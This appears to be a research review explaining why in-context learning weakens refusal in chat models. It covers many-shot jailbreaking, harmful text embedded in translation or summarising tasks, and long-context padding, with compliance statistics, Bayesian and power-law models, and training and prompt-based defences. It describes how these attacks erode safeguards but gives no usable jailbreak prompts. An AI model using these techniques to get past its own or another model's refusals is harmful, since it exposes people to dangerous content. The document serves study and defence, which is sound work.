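# Why in-context learning makes refusal fragile: candidate mechanisms and the evidence for them

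## What is refusal, and what does in-context learning do to it?

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to help with most requests but decline those that could lead to serious harm, such as a request for instructions to build a weapon. Researchers call this *refusal*. It is fairly reliable when a harmful request arrives alone. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave 100 harmful instructions to 13 openly available chat models, which refused nearly all of them. Refusal is less reliable when other text surrounds the request. A series of worked examples, a document to summarise or simply a large amount of text can each change what a model does with harmful material, even though the model itself is unchanged.

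The main suspected cause of fragile refusal is *in-context learning*, in which a model adapts to examples or instructions in its input without any change to its weights (the billions of numbers learned in training). Researchers disagree about how it would weaken refusal, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing roughly what a language model computes.

### Refusal as a prediction

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, over and over until the answer ends. The probability of a whole text is then a product of next-token probabilities, as the survey *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024) sets out:

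p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a token and the bar means "given". Long products of small numbers are awkward, so researchers usually work with the *negative log-likelihood*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability. A text's negative log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' values, and a lower total means a more likely text.

Each factor in the product depends on all the text before it, so the probability that a model refuses a given request depends on the text that precedes the request.

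Models learn to refuse during training. In *pretraining*, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts a huge collection of text well, which produces a model that can continue documents. *Post-training* turns this model into a helpful and safe assistant, either with supervised examples of good answers or with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more probable. Post-training also includes harmful requests with refusals as the preferred response, so the opening words of a refusal ("I'm sorry", "I cannot") become the most likely continuation of a harmful request. Some products also screen inputs and outputs with separate classifiers, but refusal here means the model's own behaviour.

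What a model learns from this training depends a good deal on how the answers are written. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training answers that contained a refusal statement, a rationale or both, on models from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-72B. Including the refusal statement made models decline more harmless requests. Training on the rationale alone gave the lowest rate of these false refusals, at comparable safety. Answer length did not explain the difference, since cutting the rationale to one sentence produced only small and mixed changes. So even without any unusual context, the trained behaviour does not fully match the rule "decline what is harmful".

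Measuring refusal is also not straightforward. Arditi and colleagues scored each answer twice, once by searching for stock phrases of apology and once by having a second model judge whether the content was harmful. The two scores can conflict, because a model may apologise and then answer anyway, or use no stock phrase and still produce nothing useful. The quantity of interest is the *harmful-compliance rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Studies approximate it in different ways, which explains some of their disagreements.

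### In-context learning

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) brought in-context learning to wide attention with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, or weights. Until then, getting a language model to do a new task well usually meant training it further on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues instead left the weights unchanged and put worked examples in the input, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case for the model to complete. Each worked example is called a *demonstration* or *shot*.

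*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of in-context learning. The input pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends with "goodbye". No instruction mentions translation or French, yet "au revoir" becomes the likely continuation. If the French words were replaced with Spanish ones, the model would favour "adiós" without any change to its weights.

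It is an open question whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training, and Brown and colleagues meant the term "in-context learning" to be neutral between the two. Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models still performed accurately when the demonstrations had random answers. That fits recognition better, at least for common tasks, because a model can't learn the right answers from random ones.

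Lampinen and colleagues also argue for using the term "in-context learning" much more broadly, to cover any case where earlier text improves the prediction of later text, including following an instruction, playing a role or working out what a pronoun refers to. A developer cannot protect refusal by removing in-context learning in this sense, because a chat model without it could not follow instructions. Presumably it also could not tell from a conversation that a request is harmful. Refusing and adapting to context both come from the same next-token prediction, and the weights that support them are not cleanly separate.

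### Three effects of context

The claim that "context" weakens refusal covers at least three phenomena, though writers often treat them as one. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

In **demonstrations of compliance**, the context contains examples of an assistant answering harmful requests, followed by a new harmful request. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that Claude 2.0, a 2023 model, still refused after a handful of such examples but refused less often after many more, up to 256. This case most closely resembles the French word pairs, with compliance as the demonstrated task.

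**Harmful material inside an ordinary task.** The context contains no examples. The instruction is harmless, such as to translate or summarise a text, but the text itself is harmful. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, tested nine models on nine such tasks, using 1,357 harmful texts. Averaged over the models, 51% of translations and 40% of summaries were harmful. Averaged over the tasks, the rate was 4% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, 22% for GPT-4 Turbo and 36% for the much newer GPT-5.2.

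These figures measure how often an automatic classifier labelled an output harmful, not how often the model failed to refuse. A faithful translation of a harmful text counts as harmful, even though the user already had the text. When the task was to write new posts on the same topic, only 7% of outputs were harmful, but such posts draw less on the supplied text, so the low figure could reflect milder content as easily as more refusals.

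An older study, *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2023), found the opposite ordering of tasks. It counted whether a model carried out the task or declined it, mostly using two Llama 2 models. The models carried out summarisation most often and translation least often. On a sample of 100 harmful documents, Google's Gemini-pro summarised 28 and translated 4. Both studies included translation into Chinese, so the choice of language probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The studies used different models, documents and especially measures, and nobody has yet separated the effects of these differences. Together, they suggest that the task a model is asked to perform on harmful material makes a large difference, and that which task is weakest depends on the model and the measure.

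Lengthening the input can change how often a model refuses, even when the added text has nothing to do with the request. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) gave harmful tasks to AI agents (models that act through software tools) and padded the input with up to 200,000 random tokens, in most runs after the task description. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, went from refusing about 5% of the tasks to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only to about half its starting level according to the results section. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout.

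The padding also sharply reduced performance on harmless tasks, where GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40% and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Hadeliya and colleagues doubt that safety training produced all the extra refusals. A model that has lost track of its task may decline for reasons unrelated to harm, or may stop refusing but be unable to do the harmful task. Length by itself therefore seems to disrupt the model generally rather than make it steadily more compliant.

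Many real inputs combine these effects. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) attached documents averaging 5,424 words to 1,543 risky instructions and tested 16 models, most of them from 2024. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters responded safely 74% of the time without the document and 13% with it. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from 90% to 78%. Models responded less safely when the attached text was relevant to the instruction and when the input was longer.

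But part of the drop comes from the scoring. In the long condition, Lu and colleagues tested each instruction once before the document and once after it, and counted a case as safe only if both responses were safe. The short condition had a single response. If failures in the two placements were independent, this rule alone would lower Haiku's safety rate from 90% to about 81%, most of its decline. It would lower the Llama model's rate only to 55%, so a large effect remains for that model. The instructions were also written to go with their documents, so some may be less risky without them.

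### How researchers look inside a model

Behavioural tests like these show that refusal changes with context. To see where in the network it changes, researchers need some access to the internal computation, so in practice they mostly use open models.

Nearly all current chat models are *transformers*, networks built from a stack of layers. At each position in the text the network keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds its output to it. Leaving out details, Arditi and colleagues write one layer's work at position i in two steps:

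x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ′ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes one position at a time. The attention step consists of many *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into next-token probabilities.

In the two equations, only the attention step takes in information from other positions, so a demonstration or an attached document can affect the answer only through attention heads. The equations don't identify which heads are involved or what information they carry.

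A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect some property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, so the evidence is correlational. Plots of where an attention head draws its information from are also correlational evidence.

Interventions give causal evidence because the researcher changes something inside the network and watches the output. *Ablation* removes a component, or a direction in the residual stream. *Steering* adds a chosen vector to the internal activity. Arditi and colleagues used both to identify a *refusal direction*. Removing it stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse. *Activation patching* copies internal activity from one run of the model into another, for example from a run with demonstrations into a run without them.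 If the second run then shows the changed behaviour, the copied activity was enough to cause it.

If ablating a component abolishes refusal, the model needed that component to refuse, but a long context might disrupt refusal elsewhere in the network. Interventions can also push a network into states that no real input would produce, so a good experiment checks that the model otherwise behaves normally. Patching between two natural runs reduces this problem, though mixing activations from different runs can also create unnatural states.

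### The candidate explanations

Researchers have no agreed theory of in-context learning even for harmless tasks. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists accounts based on Bayesian inference, gradient descent, linear regression and meta-learning (learning how to learn), among others. For refusal, there are four main proposals. First, the model may infer from the context which task it has been set, and enough evidence for "answer everything" may outweigh the expectation of refusing that it learned in post-training. Second, the model may comply because next-token prediction favours continuing whatever pattern the text has established. Third, developers may concentrate safety training on direct questions and cover tasks such as summarising thinly, which is the explanation Fu and colleagues favour for their own results. Fourth, the network's internal signal for refusal,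 or the attention that feeds it, may weaken as other text competes with the request. Several of these could be true at once, and they may not contribute equally to each of the three effects.

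## How does refusal weaken as examples accumulate, and does training stop it?

The effect of compliance demonstrations is the easiest of the three to measure precisely, because a researcher can add examples one at a time and record how refusal changes. The founding measurement comes from the many-shot study by Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic. They worked mostly with Claude 2.0, so their compliance rates are out of date, but two of their claims still matter. The first is that refusal weakens along a smooth, predictable curve as examples accumulate. The second is that safety training shifts this curve without flattening it. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) dispute this in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*.

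### Compliance by number of demonstrations

The Anthropic team ran three kinds of test. In the first, the model received requests that break AI companies' usage policies, and a classifier judged whether it refused them. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy. In the third, the questions were harmless and the examples demonstrated insulting the person asking. Only the first measures refusal itself. The classifier was Claude 2.0 itself, given about a dozen labelled examples, and it agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 responses.

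Claude 2.0 answered these shares of the harmful requests:

| Demonstrations | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

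The unrounded figures are all multiples of 1/256, so each category apparently had 256 requests, and a rate of 0.4% means one answered request. With up to 8 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 answered at most three requests in any category. The rate then climbed steeply and was still rising in most categories at 205 demonstrations, when the input was nearly 70,000 tokens long. Anthropic published no error bars, but with 256 requests, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points. The small rise for discrimination between 128 and 205 demonstrations could therefore be noise, but the overall trend is too large to be noise.

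Anthropic's summary is that there is no effect at 5 demonstrations and a consistent effect at 256. This is fair for harmful requests, but other behaviours changed much sooner. The rate of insulting responses passed 50% after about 8 demonstrations and 90% by 256. On the personality questions, all five models, including GPT-4, gave the malign answer nearly every time by around 128 demonstrations. Refusal of harmful requests may have taken the most demonstrations to weaken because developers train models directly to refuse them.

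A separate group at Anthropic repeated the experiment with its own code on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of them after 128 demonstrations. The best earlier method in the benchmark's published results had reached 2% on the same model.

### A formula for the decline

Compliance rates are uninformative near zero. If a model answers none of 256 requests, its true rate could be one in a thousand or one in a billion. Anthropic therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of particular harmful answers, which keeps changing even while the model almost never produces them. Averaged over many requests, the NLL followed a power law:

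NLL(n) = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of demonstrations. C sets the height of the curve, and if K is zero, C is the NLL after one demonstration. The exponent α sets how fast the curve falls. K is the floor that the NLL approaches as n grows without limit. The probability of the harmful answer is e^(−NLL), so it can never exceed e^(−K). NLL is measured in *nats* because it uses natural logarithms.

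If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line:

ln NLL = ln C − α ln n

On a graph with logarithmic axes, C fixes the intercept and α the slope, and researchers use those words for them.

As an invented example, suppose a short harmful answer has C = 4, α = 0.3 and K = 0. Its NLL is 4 nats (a probability of about 1.8%) after one demonstration, 2.14 (12%) after 8, 1.41 (24%) after 32 and 0.76 (47%) after 256. Doubling the number of demonstrations multiplies the NLL by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81.

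If a developer doubles C to 8, one demonstration gives a probability of only 0.03%, and 256 give 22%. Getting back to 47% takes 2^(1/0.3), or about 10, times as many demonstrations, roughly 2,600.

Suppose instead that C stays at 4 and α falls by half, to 0.15. One demonstration still gives 1.8%, but reaching 47% now takes 256², or 65,536, demonstrations. Lowering the exponent raises the required number to a power, while raising the intercept only multiplies it by a constant. A constant factor may not protect a model for long, because context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) have grown a great deal. A floor of K = 3 would be better still, because no number of demonstrations could then push the probability past 5%.

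### What the likelihoods include

The real NLL values look quite different from the example. Anthropic added up the NLL of every token in an answer, and many of the harmful answers are paragraphs long, so the totals for harmful requests run to several hundred nats. A total like that mixes two quantities, which the product rule for probabilities separates:

−ln p(answer) = −ln p(comply) − ln p(wording | comply)

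The compliance term is the one that matters for refusal. The wording term measures how predictable the exact text is once the model has started to answer. If a model complied with one request in a million, the compliance term would be only about 14 nats, so most of a 400-nat total would have to come from the wording term. Demonstrations also make the wording more predictable, because they show the model the usual length, tone and layout of the answers.

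On long answers, the fitted exponent α may therefore mostly measure how quickly the model picks up the style of the demonstrated answers, and the published exponents don't separate this from how quickly refusal weakens. The compliance rates in the table don't have this problem, so they still show that refusal weakens. The yes-or-no questions also avoid the problem because their answers are too short for style to matter much, but they don't test refusal.

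The average also doesn't show how much the results vary between requests. Converting an average NLL back into a probability gives a geometric mean, not the share of requests that the model would answer. A few very improbable answers can lower that mean sharply.

Adding demonstrations also makes the input longer, and length by itself can disrupt refusal. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), which tested contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, found that context length mattered more than the content of the demonstrations.

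Length can't be the whole explanation for Claude 2.0, however, because the topics of the demonstrations made a large difference. When Anthropic tested requests about deception after demonstrations that all concerned discrimination, the model kept refusing. When the demonstrations came from every category except deception, compliance rose about as much as it did after demonstrations of deception. For requests in the other categories, mixed demonstrations that excluded the requested category were usually less effective than matching ones, but compliance still rose as their number grew.

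This is roughly what one would expect if the model were inferring a task, since examples on one topic are weak evidence about how to treat others. It also means that the number of demonstrations does not fully describe the context.

### The same curve on harmless tasks

Anthropic ran the same analysis on six sets of harmless questions, including logic, trivia and common sense. The negative log-likelihood of the expected answers again followed a power law. Anthropic takes this as some evidence that harmful demonstrations work through the same mechanisms as in-context learning in general, which would make it hard to protect refusal without also affecting in-context learning.

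The effect of harmful demonstrations follows the same curve as ordinary in-context learning, so no special mechanism is needed to explain it. If ordinary in-context learning improves with diminishing returns as examples accumulate, the effect of harmful demonstrations should grow in the same way, as observed.

It's weaker evidence that the same parts of the network are responsible. Many processes improve quickly at first and then slowly, and a formula with three adjustable numbers can fit many such curves. Anthropic found that a formula with a fourth adjustable number described some of the data better, and showed that a simplified model of attention also yields a power law. The wording term is another reason for caution, because any kind of text becomes easier to predict after many similar examples. The curve for long harmful answers would therefore fall even if refusal had a separate mechanism.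 The comparison also spans two stages of training, because the harmless tests used the pretrained model that became Claude 2.0 after post-training.

Changing one kind of learning and checking whether the other changes too would give stronger evidence. The training experiments described below partly do this.

Model size also seems to matter. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of the harmful answer. Anthropic suggests that this might make larger models more vulnerable. But in an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a formula with one exponent for all sizes fitted two sets of harmless questions well, with size affecting only the floor. The same formula did not fit the psychopathy questions. Whether size speeds up in-context learning may therefore depend on the task. Later models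 also differ from these in their training as well as their size.

### Does training flatten the curve?

Anthropic measured how the curve changed during ordinary post-training, using both supervised learning and reinforcement learning on general dialogues. Both methods raised the intercept, so harmful answers became less likely at any given number of demonstrations, but neither lowered the exponent, so additional demonstrations still eroded the gain at the same proportional rate.

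The rise could be an artefact of reinforcement learning, which can make a model's predictions more sharply peaked and so make any unusual answer look less likely. Anthropic tested this by adjusting the *temperature*, a setting that flattens or sharpens the predicted probabilities, and found that the sharpening accounted for only a small part of the rise.

Anthropic then trained directly against the problem. The supervised training data contained inputs with up to 10 demonstrations, some harmful and some harmless, and the final answer was always harmless. The tests used up to 30 demonstrations. In a parallel experiment, Anthropic trained a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning, replacing the usual safety portion of the training mix with inputs of the same kind. In both experiments, the intercept rose, while the exponent for harmful answers stayed about the same and the floor K did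 not shift noticeably.

After the supervised training, harmless demonstrations no longer made harmless answers more likely. The slope of that curve went to roughly zero, presumably because the model already gave such answers by default. Harmful demonstrations could still make harmful answers more likely.

Anthropic concluded that none of this training gave lasting protection, but did not rule out that a qualitatively different method might.

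Ackerman and Panickssery reached a more optimistic conclusion. (Panickssery also worked on the Anthropic study.) They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on about 4,000 examples. Many contained between 8 and 65 demonstrations of bad behaviour, followed by an appropriate final response. The rest were normal conversations and number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's ability to learn from context.

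They tested the model on held-out examples from the two sources of bad behaviour used in training, Harmful1 and Insults, and on two sets of harmful requests from other sources. Two other language models judged whether each answer was appropriate. The tests used 48 demonstrations, except for those on Harmful3, one of the sets not used in training, which used 28.

| Test set | Inappropriate answers before fine-tuning | Inappropriate answers after | Slope after |
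|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | 44–46% | 2% | −0.011 |
| Harmful2 | 29% | 1% | +0.010 |
| Harmful3 | 21–22% | 4% | +0.002 |
| Insults | 96–97% | 0–3% | +0.001 |

The ranges show where the two judges differed. A negative slope means that extra demonstrations still make the bad answer more likely. The fine-tuned model no longer had a negative slope on three of the test sets, but it still had one on Harmful1, even though its training had included similar examples. Without the usual tags that mark who is speaking, the slope on Harmful1 was −0.022 before fine-tuning and −0.013 after, so fine-tuning removed less than half of the effect.

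After fine-tuning, the model could still learn in context from harmless material. It learned from examples alone to label strings of ones and zeros as odd or even, and performed essentially the same as before. It also did about as well on a standard test of conversation and refused fewer harmless requests. Its style got somewhat worse, since the judges usually preferred the original model's answers in long harmless conversations.

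Ackerman and Panickssery tested only one small model and one main learning task, but their result suggests that training can weaken the influence of harmful demonstrations fairly selectively. If harmful and harmless in-context learning relied on exactly the same components in the same way, flattening the curve for harmful learning should also have damaged harmless learning. The two could still share most of their components, with training acting on a later step, such as how the model uses what it has learned.

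### Do the two results conflict?

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Anthropic | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0 family | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Demonstrations in training | 1 to 10 | 8 to 65 |
| Demonstrations in tests | 1 to 30 | 0 to 48 |
| Measure after targeted training | Likelihood of harmful answers | Likelihood, plus judged answers |
| Slope after targeted training | Largely unchanged | Close to zero or positive on three sets, negative on one |

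Anthropic summed the NLL over a whole answer, while Ackerman and Panickssery averaged it per token, but this difference probably doesn't matter. Dividing by the length of a fixed answer changes C but not α, so it could move the intercept but could hardly turn a steep curve into a flat one.

The range of demonstrations is a more serious candidate, but it is unlikely to explain everything. Ackerman and Panickssery tested their model almost entirely within the range it had seen in training, whereas Anthropic tested up to three times beyond its model's training range. A model can learn to resist inputs like its training examples and still fail on longer ones. But Anthropic's tests also included the 1 to 10 demonstrations covered in training, and the slope was similar across the whole range.

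Ackerman and Panickssery give a different explanation, that their training data were more varied. Half of their examples of bad behaviour used unfamiliar tags to mark the speakers. They report that without those examples, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. They also suspect that the small Llama model was easier to protect in some conditions because it had trouble following unfamiliar tags.

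The fine-tuned model may also have learned to treat a long run of harmful answers as a cue to respond differently, because every training input with bad behaviour had at least 8 demonstrations and ended in an appropriate response. That would explain the positive slope on Harmful2, where more demonstrations made the harmful answer less likely. If so, the training could protect quite well against long runs of examples without strengthening refusal in other contexts. The published tests can't distinguish this from a more general improvement.

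The two results conflict as general claims about fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery found a counterexample to the idea that training moves only the intercept, at least for a small model and up to 48 demonstrations. They haven't shown that refusal would survive hundreds of demonstrations.

Ackerman and Panickssery's own projection gives some reason for doubt. They estimate that the fine-tuned model would start giving harmful answers to Harmful1 requests at about 256 demonstrations, or roughly 32,000 tokens. They treat this as out of reach because they give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens. But *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) gives it as 128,000 tokens, and Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), lists the model as a long-context one. If so, 256 demonstrations would easily fit. The projection is an extrapolation from 48 demonstrations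 with a loosely estimated threshold, so the model might fail with fewer demonstrations or withstand more.

Anthropic's pessimism about unlimited contexts is also an extrapolation, because its tests after targeted training stopped at 30 demonstrations. Anthropic notes that a higher intercept might be enough for products that accept only short inputs.

More general safety training also reduces compliance with harmful requests but doesn't eliminate it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested two published fine-tuning methods, MTSA and MUSE, which train models to stay safe over several turns of conversation. After harmful demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 63.5% of HarmBench requests without extra training, 28% with MTSA and 25% with MUSE. MUSE also raised the model's refusal rate on the harmless requests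 in XSTest, which only sound dangerous, from 9% to 28%. Neither method was designed for long runs of demonstrations, so these results don't show the best that training could achieve.

### Warnings and refusals placed in the context

A developer can also try to counter harmful demonstrations by adding text to the input. Anthropic tested two versions of this on Claude 2.0 with 205 harmful demonstrations. Putting 20 examples of refusal before the harmful demonstrations reduced compliance only from 61% to 54%. Putting a short warning before the demonstrations and another after the final request reduced it from 61% to 2%.

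Anthropic describes the requests in this test as concerning deception in its main text, but as 256 requests from all the harm categories in an appendix. The 61% starting rate fits the appendix better, since the four categories in the earlier table average 59% at 205 demonstrations, while deception alone is at 73%. The drop to 2% is large either way, and it suggests that the demonstrations left the model's ability to refuse intact and that a little text could bring refusal back.

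Much of the advantage of Anthropic's warnings over its refusal examples could come from position, because only the warnings included text after the request. Chen and colleagues added a single refusal example at different positions in inputs to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Compliance with HarmBench requests was 63.5% without the example, 58% with it at the start of the context, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it after the final request.

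Chen and colleagues' tests on harmless inputs suggest that an example placed after the request does not work merely by distracting the model from the request. The Llama model refused 9.2% of XSTest requests with the added example and 9.0% without it, and its scores on general ability tests fell only slightly. Anthropic did not measure how its warnings affect responses to harmless requests, and says that anyone planning to rely on them should measure this first.

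The power law is also limited because it accounts for the number of demonstrations but not the position of other text. A few sentences near the end of the input can outweigh hundreds of earlier examples. The fitted curves therefore describe how compliance changes with the number of demonstrations when the rest of the context stays fixed.

### Newer models

Later models still become more compliant as harmful demonstrations accumulate, but some start from much lower rates. With 256 demonstrations, Chen and colleagues measured compliance rates of 10.7% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3, an open model. Claude 2.0 had reached 31% on HarmBench with 128 demonstrations. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different demonstrations and classifiers to judge the answers.

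Two small open models did worse in the same tests, with compliance peaking at 63.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 39.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Llama model peaked at 64 demonstrations rather than 256, so its compliance did not rise steadily throughout. The exact shape of these curves is uncertain because the paper attributes the Llama model's 63.5% to 32 demonstrations in one place and 64 in another, and the Qwen figure has a similar problem.

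Refusal also weakens with more demonstrations in models that accept images as well as text. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports this for all seven such models it tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5.

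## Is the model inferring which task it has been set?

The decline of refusal as demonstrations accumulate makes sense if the demonstrations act as evidence about what kind of text the model is predicting. A model needs some estimate of this to predict well, because a recipe and a court judgment continue differently. The opening words usually show which it is. A conversation in which an assistant has answered fifty harmful requests is much more likely to come from a source that answers everything than from one that refuses, so a good predictor would give a high probability to another compliant answer.

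Researchers make this idea precise with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating the probability of a hypothesis given evidence. The probability before considering the evidence in the context is called the *prior*, and the probability afterwards is called the *posterior*. Xie, Liang and colleagues applied the rule to in-context learning in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), which the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes as the first work to do so.

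### Inferring the source of a text

Xie and colleagues imagine that every document in the pretraining data arises in two steps. Some process first picks a hidden *concept*, such as the conventions of short biographies, and then produces the words according to that concept. A model that has learned to predict such documents must average over the concepts that could lie behind a prompt:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

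The sum runs over all concepts, and the last factor is the posterior. As examples accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the concept that best fits them, and the output becomes what that concept predicts.

In the paper's example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Real biographies don't go from one person's nationality to the next person's name, so the prompt as a whole is improbable as natural text. The paper's main theorem is that, despite this mismatch, the most likely prediction becomes the right one as the number of examples grows without limit, provided that the information each example gives about the correct concept outweighs the interference from the unnatural transitions between examples.

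The theorem also assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly, and that the concept behind the examples is one of those in the pretraining data. In the theorem's setting, each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that such a result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

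Xie and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset called GINC, with five concepts and about 10 million tokens. Small networks trained on it were more accurate when the prompt contained more examples, up to 64, and when the examples were longer. In-context learning did not appear when the training data contained only one concept, or when it contained every possible transition between tokens at random. It also failed on prompts from five concepts absent from the training data.

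The failure on new concepts suggests that in-context learning works by recognizing a known task, at least in these small models. If the same holds for refusal, demonstrations of compliance would increase the weight of a kind of text the model could already predict, rather than teach it to comply. This is plausible for chat models, since their pretraining data presumably include many people answering dangerous questions without hesitation, and post-training may only have made such text less likely by default.

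### Adding up the evidence

The simplest version for refusal has two hypotheses about the source of a conversation. Under C, the source complies with every request. Under R, it refuses harmful ones. For a context x, Bayes' rule gives

p(C | x) = p(x | C) × p(C) / p(x)

and the same expression with R in place of C. Dividing one by the other cancels p(x) and leaves the *posterior odds*:

p(C | x) / p(R | x) = [p(C) / p(R)] × [p(x | C) / p(x | R)]

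Suppose that x consists of n demonstrations, x₁ to xₙ, and that they are independent of one another once the source is fixed. The last ratio is then a product of n smaller ratios, one for each demonstration. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln [p(C | x) / p(R | x)] = ln [p(C) / p(R)] + Σ ln [p(xᵢ | C) / p(xᵢ | R)]

The log posterior odds are therefore the log prior odds plus the sum of the log likelihood ratios. Each likelihood ratio is the probability of a demonstration under C divided by its probability under R.

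Suppose, for illustration, that the prior odds of C are one in a million and that each demonstration doubles them. After ten demonstrations the odds are still only about one in a thousand, but after twenty they are about even.

Demonstrations may also provide less evidence than this, since similar examples are not independent if the later ones are predictable from the earlier ones. If, to invent another figure, n demonstrations double the odds only √n times, then reaching even odds, which takes 20 doublings, requires 20², or 400, demonstrations.

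| Probability of C | Demonstrations needed if each counts fully | Demonstrations needed if only the square root counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 |
| 12% | 17 | 289 |
| 51% | 20 | 400 |
| 89% | 23 | 529 |

In both columns the probability stays near zero for a long time, climbs quickly and then levels off, forming an S-shaped curve called a *sigmoid*. This would explain why a handful of harmful demonstrations can seem to do nothing, even though each one moves the log odds. Claude 2.0's compliance rose more gradually than this example suggests, but those rates average over many requests, which may have different priors.

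Safety training could change several things in this example. Cutting the prior odds by another factor of a thousand raises the number of demonstrations needed from 20 to 30, or from 400 to 900 under the square-root rule. Halving each demonstration's log likelihood ratio instead raises the number to 40, or to 1,600 under the square-root rule. If demonstrations were equally probable under both hypotheses, no number of them would be enough. Training could also change what the model does under C, so that it sometimes refuses even when C has nearly all the weight.

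Some of the earlier results fit this tally. In Anthropic's tests, placing 20 refusals before 205 harmful demonstrations reduced compliance only slightly. If a refusal counts about as much as a compliant answer, the refusals would cancel only 20 of the 205 demonstrations, so the drop should be small. The weaker effect of demonstrations on unrelated topics also fits, since their likelihood ratios would be smaller.

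### Does post-training change only the prior?

If the Bayesian account is right, a researcher should be able to fit it to measured curves and read off the prior. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, set out to do this. They derived a formula for the probability of the demonstrated kind of answer after n demonstrations. With two hypotheses, it is equivalent to a weighted average:

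p(n) = w × P⁺ + (1 − w) × P⁻

w = ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn)]

P⁺ is the probability of the answer if the demonstrated task is the right one, and P⁻ is its probability otherwise. The prior probabilities of these two cases are ρ⁺ and ρ⁻, and w is the posterior weight of the demonstrated task. K is an adjustable parameter for how efficiently the model uses each demonstration. As the number of demonstrations n grows, w approaches 1 and the curve approaches its upper limit, P⁺.

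The derivation treats all demonstrations as identical and independent. K changes how much every demonstration counts, but the total evidence still grows in proportion to their number, unlike in the square-root example.

Arora and colleagues compared the formula with three curves that have no Bayesian derivation: Anthropic's power law, Anthropic's version of it with a fourth adjustable number, and an S-shaped logistic curve drawn against the logarithm of n. They trained small networks on GINC data, then measured seven Gemma and Llama chat models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The table gives each curve's average error divided by the average value it was meant to match.

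| Curve | GINC, fitted to all the data | GINC, predicted from the first 5% | Seven chat models, fitted to all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Power law with a fourth number | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |

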